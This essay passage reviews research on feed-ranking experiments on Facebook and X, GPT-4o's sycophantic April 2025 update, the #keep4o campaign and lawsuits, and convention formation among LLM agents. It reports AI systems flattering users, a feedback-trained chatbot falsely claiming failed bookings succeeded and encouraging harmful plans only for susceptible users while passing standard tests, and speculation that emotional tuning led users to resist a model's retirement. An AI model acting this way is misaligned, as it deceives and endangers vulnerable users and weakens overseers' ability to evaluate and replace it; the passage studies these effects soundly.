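Facebook kept adding signals. Its *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes how the company asked users to list their closest friends, looked for patterns such as appearing in the same photos, and used those patterns to predict which friends every user was closest to. These surveys can correct a wrong guess about who matters to a user, but they don't measure whether an argument under a friend's post was worthwhile.

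If the company meant its stated aim, the ranking system worked as designed by finding posts that people reacted to, but too many of those posts were of a kind the company did not want.

### What Twitter's ranking put first

Researchers measuring the effect of a ranking have to separate it from users' own choices, because someone with an angry feed may simply follow angry people. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues did this by comparing two lists for each of 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

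The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far ratings typically fall from their average. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. They also reported more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness. The researchers had expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, since a service wants them to return.

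To test whether people liked the ranking, the researchers asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranking kept people on the service longer. As with the teasing headline, time spent was a poor measure of what people wanted, at least for politics.

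Ranking by stated preference would not be a simple fix. When the researchers re-sorted each participant's tweets by what that person said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because this removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. There were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so the study can't show what would happen if a service could search for polite tweets from the other side.

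The audit measured what people felt just after reading a tweet. Finding out whether a feed changes their politics is harder and requires researchers to alter feeds for longer.

### Switching off the ranking during the 2020 election

The largest attempt came from a partnership between Meta, Facebook's parent company, and outside academics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, covering the American presidential election. *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023) reports about 40,000 volunteers.

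According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a statement from the research team, Facebook's chronological feed contained 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6 per cent of the usual feed. But it contained 43 per cent fewer uncivil posts. Participants with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the services each day than those with the usual feed. They spent 37 per cent more time than the average American user, while participants with the usual feed spent 73 per cent more.

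After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' political knowledge, polarisation over issues, or affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other party).

Two related experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes. In the other experiment, the team removed all reshared posts, and polarisation did not change. CSMaP reports that the removal cut content from untrustworthy sources by 31 per cent but also cut political news by more than half, and that participants knew less about the news afterwards.

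The academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Michael Wagner, who observed the project at its invitation, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These "break-glass" measures were in force during part of the experiment, but the published study did not report them. Using another Meta data set, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with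 the experiment. The ranked feed may have compared well with the chronological feed partly because of these emergency changes.

Guess and colleagues had found 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 per cent fall and were in force throughout, the difference without them would have been about 22 per cent, still in the ranked feed's favour. This estimate is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The changes are a more serious problem for the finding on attitudes, because an experiment run while they were reducing untrustworthy content in the usual feed can't show that the feed has no effect in an ordinary month.

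### Two experiments on X

Researchers can also alter a feed without the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe a browser extension they wrote to reorder X's feed as the page loaded. They ran the experiment with 1,256 participants in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published it the following year. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. Posts that expressed at least four of these, here called hostile posts, made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

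Each experiment began with three days without changes, followed by a week of treatment. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. In the other, it added about 11 such posts a day. Each experiment also had a control group whose feeds kept their original order.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week feeling 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise. The first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it may be tiny. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions by similar amounts, which is less likely to be due to chance than either result alone. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just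 giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term growth in American partisan hostility. The comparison makes 2 degrees sound like a lot, but it also means that the long-term growth is slow. The treatment changed anger by about 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

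In trials, showing people fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on how often they visited, liked or reshared. If that holds in larger trials, a company could show fewer hostile posts with little loss of engagement. Hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts attracted more than non-political ones. A ranking based on engagement might therefore spread hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

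Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off separately.

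Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people towards conservative positions. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also gave somewhat higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. A combined index of these attitudes rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Their party loyalty and their feelings about the other party did not change.

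Switching the ranking off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This group was about three times as large as the one used to test switching the ranking on, so the researchers would very probably have detected an effect as large as the one they found there.

The posts people saw and the accounts they followed may explain why. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts hardly differed. Posts from news organisations made up 11 per cent of the ranked feed and 27 per cent of the chronological one. People who switched to the ranked feed also began following more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the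 feeds of people who had never switched. Switching back to the chronological feed does not unfollow anyone, so people keep seeing posts from the activists they began following while using the ranked feed.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | Length | Feelings about the other party | Views on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change in polarisation |
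| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down (X) | 1 week | About 2 degrees | Not reported |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on (X) | 7 weeks | No clear change | More conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off (X) | 7 weeks | No clear change | No clear change |

The shortest experiment was the only one to change feelings about the other party, so length does not explain the pattern. It was also the only one to target hostile posts specifically. Switching to a chronological feed is much less targeted. On Facebook, the switch brought in more political and untrustworthy posts while removing uncivil ones, and these changes could have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

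The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up 13.5 per cent of the average participant's Facebook feed in 2020, against about half of the posts on X in 2023, so the same change to the ranking affects more political posts on X. The studies also measured different outcomes. A measure of polarisation can miss a shift in one direction, because people can become more conservative about Ukraine without disliking Democrats more.

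Gauthier and colleagues think the difference between switching a ranked feed on and switching it off helps explain why the 2020 experiment found no effect. Its participants had used Facebook's ranking before the experiment began, so any lasting effect had already happened. This explanation is persuasive, partly because X's users also showed no response when the ranking was switched off. Its weakness is that the people on X's chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated on average, and the researchers adjusted for such traits but could not adjust for unmeasured ones, such as a liking for control. A better test would assign new accounts to one feed or the other from their first day, but only a platform could easily run it.

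None of these experiments could measure the effect the Polish party described, because each changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of a platform's users. Politicians kept writing for the usual ranking, which everyone else still had, so participants with chronological feeds still read posts written to do well in ranked ones. Measuring the ranking's effect on political speech in general would require changing it for a whole country and comparing the parties' messages there with those in other countries.

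### An actor in politics, or its owner's means?

Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from Bocconi University in Milan, suggests that an algorithm may be the most powerful political actor present. The Polish party's behaviour gives this some support. Its staff learned to anticipate how the ranking would respond to their messages and rewrote them accordingly, as people do when dealing with a social actor. The parties adjusted to the feed, but they complained to Facebook and attributed the feed's ranking to the company.

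A feed also lacks political motivations, as far as anyone has shown. It predicts replies and clicks, and its score doesn't depend on who wins an election. It may therefore fail List and Pettit's test as a political agent, even if it represents users' habits very well.

There is good evidence for calling the feed a tool of its owner. Facebook's staff chose the five points and later took them away from "angry", and 63 changes in one election season amount to considerable control over what voters saw. Yet an owner can control the scoring without choosing the political result. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. If the tilt appeared under different owners, part of it probably came from how users react, though this is only weak evidence because the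 system changed a good deal in between.

An auditor with access to the system could learn more by taking conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted reactions and checking whether the system ranks them equally. If conservative posts still ranked higher, someone had probably built a preference into the scoring. If the difference disappeared, the tilt came from the predictions, and the auditor could compare those with what users did. Dated records of changes would also help, because a jump in the tilt on the day engineers altered the scoring would suggest a decision, while a slow drift without any alteration would suggest learning. X had published source code a few months before the 2023 experiment, but code without the trained weights can't show whether the tilt was built in or learned. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register even significant changes to their ranking,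 and that the public still does not know when most of the 63 took effect.

Until such evidence exists, it makes most sense to treat a feed as its owner's tool, even though the owner may not have intended its political effects. The owner is then responsible for more than it planned. A Facebook employee had asked about controversial posts before the new points took effect, so the company at least accepted a risk it knew about. According to Bagchi and colleagues, some employees also say that Facebook withdrew its emergency measures for the sake of growth. If so, the company chose the ranking that followed, even if its engineers could not have predicted which posts would benefit.

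## GPT-4o: a chatbot trained on users' approval, and the users who campaigned to keep it

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to learn from conversations with the public. Some users sent it racist and abusive remarks, partly through a feature that made it repeat whatever they typed. Tay soon began posting such remarks itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4o in May 2024. The model learned from the public more slowly, through later versions that OpenAI trained partly on users' reactions and released under the same name. By April 2025, 500 million people a week were using the chatbot ChatGPT, whose default model was GPT-4o. That month OpenAI released a version that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether, some users mourned it as a friend.

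### How a language model learns what people prefer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Engineers first train it on good answers written by people or by existing models. Then they use reinforcement learning, with ratings of the model's responses as the reward.

No formula can calculate whether an answer is helpful, so developers commonly start from comparisons. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to give every answer a score, r, such that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick:

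P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point more, it is 73 per cent. When people pick A more often than predicted, training raises A's score relative to B's. The reward model can then rate millions of answers that nobody has read, but it has learned the raters' preferences, including mistaken ones.

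A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is a cheaper way to collect approval than paying raters, because the user who asked the question rates the answer for free. Unlike a paid rater, the user often has a stake in what the answer says.

OpenAI combines several such signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the result, as the points for each reaction do in a feed. Suppose a user has left a job to sell paintings, has sold none so far, and asks whether the plan is sound. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected user ratings, while a gushing one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals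 count equally, the gushing answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. The gushing answer comes out ahead whenever the main signal's share is below 62.5 per cent.

### The update of April 2025

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI thinks something similar happened. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. A longer, later account lists changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

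The company called this an early assessment. Neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed to the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on sets of test questions, where it generally did well. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each version before release thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the test scores and users' reactions more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

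The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the service. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on these measures whether or not it deserves that approval. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version complimented users, but it was also, in the company's words, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

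The model scored well but flattered users, which its designers almost certainly did not intend, since the Model Spec explicitly discourages flattery. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release, to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Why approval favours flattery

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes models that exploit the quirks of the people who judge them instead of giving better answers.

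People enjoy hearing that they are right. They also rate answers immediately, often before acting on the advice, which is the weakness Silver and Sutton saw in human ratings generally. And they may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, which is often why they asked. Answering correctly about tax, grammar and knee pain takes three kinds of knowledge, but agreeing with the user works for all three. Reinforcement learning can easily find a habit that gets a little extra approval on every topic, and the model need not intend to flatter anyone.

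Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on user approval can change a chatbot's behavior. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play its users and give thumbs up or down. They trained the chatbot on these ratings, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising. The conversations began from 128,000 situations of four kinds.

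In one kind of conversation, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another kind, which resembled therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them, which the original model had almost never done.

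Few real populations consist entirely of such users. The researchers therefore ran versions of the therapy setting in which as few as 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement of harmful plans and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Background notes described the first group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans only among the susceptible users. This policy earns the most approval, since encouraging everyone would displease 98 users in 100 and encouraging nobody would displease two. The chatbot still learned it when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

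Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent of its users susceptible. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on those tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

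The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers chose to make some of them reward harmful answers. It shows what training does when such users exist, not how common they are. It isn't evidence that GPT-4o singled anyone out, because OpenAI's reward included other signals that should discourage this. But it does show that an average over all users, which is what an A/B test measures, can hide serious harm to a few. A chatbot needs some information about a user to treat that person differently, such as a memory of past conversations. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

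### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average across three collections of prompts, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. One collection was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. The forum can be wrong, but a model with no bias towards the user should not disagree with half of its verdicts.

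Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, they recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not to. The table compares the flattered participants with the others.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
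|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives in a live chat, but that setting is the best guide to ordinary use. A warmer tone made no significant difference to either outcome, nor did telling people that the reply came from a machine. The endorsement caused the effects, so a company can't remove the problem by making its chatbot sound more formal.

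Participants trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality. They gave better ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise, which is direct evidence that approval rewards the wrong thing.

The experiments measured what people said they would do after a single exchange, not whether they apologised. The experiments also compared two chatbots, so some of the gap may come from the second persuading people that they had been wrong.

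### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from X, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Some users had named their chatbot, and one insisted that theirs, "Rui", could not exist on any other model. Others had spent months learning how to get GPT-4o to do what they needed for a business.

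Many also objected to having no choice. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52 per cent mentioned users' rights, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest. Lai acknowledges that 31 posts are too few to establish much, but the pattern fits psychological research on how people react when someone takes an option away. Speakers of other languages were upset too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart".

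Within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had asked for more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's way of talking. But in September the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and final time on 13 February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice on 29 January. Business and education customers could use it inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that the company retired the model because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates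 demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, so most users could not choose it. Given ChatGPT's size, it could still represent hundreds of thousands of people.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two reasons. Only 2 per cent of all classifiable posts were mainly about switching to something else.

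These figures describe committed campaigners, not GPT-4o's users in general. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to classify the posts, so small differences between the categories mean little.

### The lawsuits

In a series of lawsuits, families and former users describe the warmth that campaigners wanted back as a defect. They accuse OpenAI of designing GPT-4o to keep people talking, in a way that harmed those who were ill or suicidal. Complaints filed in November 2025 allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

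Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. She alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts about 41 times, and that the chatbot affirmed her feelings and urged her to keep talking to it instead of the people around her. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reported that in July Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleged that GPT-4o had endorsed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and deepened a delusion that ended in a suicide attempt. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, say he died of an accidental overdose after following the model's advice on combining drugs.

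OpenAI says it trains its models to direct people towards help when they talk about harming themselves. Responding to the Nelson suit, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the version Nelson used is no longer available, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

By June 2026 at least 18 related suits against OpenAI had been joined in a coordinated proceeding in California, and Florida had become the first American state to sue the company. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October. The plaintiffs will have to show that the chatbot's answers caused the harm, which is difficult when the person harmed was already ill. The April update also cannot account for most of what they describe, because it was in use for only a few days, while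 Carrier's complaint covers about 18 months.

### A partner, a product or an actor?

Some users treated GPT-4o as a social actor. They asked it for advice, learned how it would respond and adjusted what they told it, which is the relation Teubner described. They did not need to believe it was conscious to do this, and they became attached to it even though they knew it was software.

GPT-4o may also have played a part in the dispute over its own removal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The model would not have to plan this. Growers plant the apple trees with the sweetest fruit, though the trees don't intend it. In the same way, traits that earned GPT-4o approval in training could later have led users to defend it.

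The explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI's description of the reward doesn't mention staying in service, and there is no known evidence that the model organised its users. The version users defended in August was also not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April for excessive flattery. OpenAI could test the explanation by giving some new users a version trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and others a version trained without them, then later comparing how strongly each group objected to a replacement.

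A simpler view is that this was an ordinary consumer protest. Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe in 1985 after customers complained about the new one, and no one thought the drink itself had played an active part. Lai compares #keep4o with earlier protests against platforms, such as the blackouts Reddit users staged against changes to the site. OpenAI said it restored the model because paying customers needed time and liked the old style, reasons any software company might give. In February, when it could point to very low use, it refused to yield, as a company weighing customers' demands would.

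I think this view is right about OpenAI's decision, but it doesn't explain why these customers cared so much. Some said they never got to say goodbye, which people don't usually say when they miss a recipe. They had grown attached to the model through months of conversation, and that attachment gave the protest much of its strength.

Even so, the campaigners directed their demands at OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the plaintiffs are suing the company over what they call a defective product. This fits Teubner's point that something can be an actor in one part of society and not in another. GPT-4o was a partner in private conversation but only the object of the public dispute.

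## Shared conventions among AI agents: a laboratory experiment and the Moltbook network

Developers run some language-model agents in groups, where much of what an agent reads comes from other agents, so a group may pick up habits that no developer chose. Some of these habits may be conventions. A convention is an arbitrary way of acting that people follow because they expect others to, such as driving on the left. The Diplomacy program DORA, which is not a language model, had already settled on different conventions in two runs of self-play.

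Researchers have looked for conventions among language models in a laboratory game, where a few dozen agents choose letters, and on Moltbook, a public network that opened in January 2026 and that only AI agents were supposed to use.

### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a group can agree on a word without a leader. Software repeatedly picks two members at random. Each chooses a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Members can't see what the whole group is doing, and they get no extra points when everyone agrees.

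Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game, with letters as the names, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each agent gained 100 points when its letter matched its partner's and lost 50 when it didn't. Before every choice, an agent received the rules, the available letters in random order, and a record of its own choices, its partners' choices and the points from its last five turns. The instructions described a game with one partner and did not mention a group.

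Suppose two agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 play their first game, in which each chooses Q or M. With no record of earlier games, each is about equally likely to pick either letter. One picks Q, the other picks M, and both lose 50 points. The researchers found that an agent whose record showed only that it had played Q against M chose M next in 95 per cent of cases, while an agent with the opposite record chose Q in more than 99 per cent. If the same two agents played again, they would probably both switch and fail to match again. But each will usually meet a different partner next. If that partner picks the same letter, both gain 100 points and almost always repeat the letter in their next game. A letter that happens to be slightly more common therefore produces more matches, and more agents repeat it.

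The main experiment used groups of 24 agents, a set of ten letters and four models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. With three of the models, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round, after an average of at most about 30 games per agent. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on one letter in a similar number of rounds.

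The models' weights did not change during the game. Whatever the agents learned was in the records of their last five turns, which the software kept and added to each prompt. The agents did not choose what was recorded. A researcher could erase a group's convention by emptying its 24 records. But an agent's response to its record also depended on its weights, which affected which letter the group settled on.

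### A bias that single agents do not show

If all letters are equally good, groups should settle on each about equally often. With all 26 letters available, they always settled on A, which is easy to explain because single agents already preferred it. The surprising results came from choices where single agents had no clear preference.

The researchers recorded thousands of first choices between Q and M and found no significant preference in any of the four models. Llama 3 agents chose Q slightly more often than M, 2,565 times out of 5,000, yet all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents settled on M.

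For Llama 3.1, the imbalance appeared in an agent's third game, so testing agents with empty records would not reveal it. An agent that had failed first with Q and then with M chose M again 55 per cent of the time. If the agents had no bias between the letters, one that had failed first with M and then with Q would choose Q again equally often, but it did so only 15 per cent of the time. Differences of this kind made matches on M more common, and each match led to more choices of M.

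The team then tested how firmly a group held to its letter by starting with full agreement and adding committed agents, which always played the other letter.

| Model | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
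| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the convention. The minority needed varies too widely among models for any one figure to be a good general rule, and the figures for Llama 3 come from only three runs with a shorter memory. The evidence for a group bias in Claude is also weak, because a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about one time in twelve even if M and Q were equally likely to win.

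### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the agents had developed anything spontaneously. They pointed to a rule in the researchers' code that makes agents keep the last word they matched on, which would lead them to choose it again. They also suspected data leakage, meaning that the models' training text included research on such games and the models were repeating its findings. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the choice as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice.

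Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the rule is a standard part of the naming game. It explains why a pair keeps using the same letter, but not why pairs that first matched on different letters end up with the same one. They also asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. An agent that strictly followed the textbook advice for two players would never leave its first successful letter, which would prevent a larger group from agreeing. If agents were reciting the known solution, they would also keep the established letter when a committed minority played another.

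The reply is convincing about the bias, since no textbook predicts that agents will settle on M rather than Q, but less convincing about the agreement itself. The agents nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, a habit they may well have learned from training text. Much simpler programs also reach agreement in the naming game, and their progress closely matched that of the language models. Agreement in a group is therefore weak evidence of any special social ability. Barrie and Törnberg note that a similar problem arises with people, because economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

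Later work suggested that the bias was more general. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, took eleven pairs of words connected with stereotypes and measured how likely four models were to choose each word given every possible record. They then simulated large groups by drawing from those probabilities, which takes much less computation than running the models. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "his" and "her", single agents of all four models behaved almost alike, but groups built on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 chose "his" and groups built on the other two models chose "her".

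Chance mattered less in larger groups, and *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also reports this. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. A company that tests one agent, or twenty, could therefore miss a bias that would be certain to appear among thousands.

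In all these experiments any agent could meet any other, which is rare in practice. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents in networks where each had fixed partners. In the most unequal network, where a few agents had many partners and most had few, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was typically 16 per cent when they were placed at random, 35 per cent at the least-connected points and 3 per cent at the best-connected points, so an attacker who held the best-connected points would need few agents. Groups that mix models may be even easier to steer, since *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's convention takes over.

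### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style discussion site. An agent registered with an API key (a password for programs) and could link its account to its human operator, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). It could then post, comment, vote and join communities called "submolts". Agents typically ran on OpenClaw, software that prompted them at intervals of four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to write something. The file SOUL.md set an agent's personality, and SKILL.md contained the site's instructions and suggestions.

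*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posted about their own consciousness or declared humanity obsolete. Others founded "Crustafarianism", a religion with lobster imagery, or appeared to be inventing a private language. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) also mentions threads that criticised the agents' human operators. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800 per cent. Many people were willing to regard the posts as the agents' own acts.

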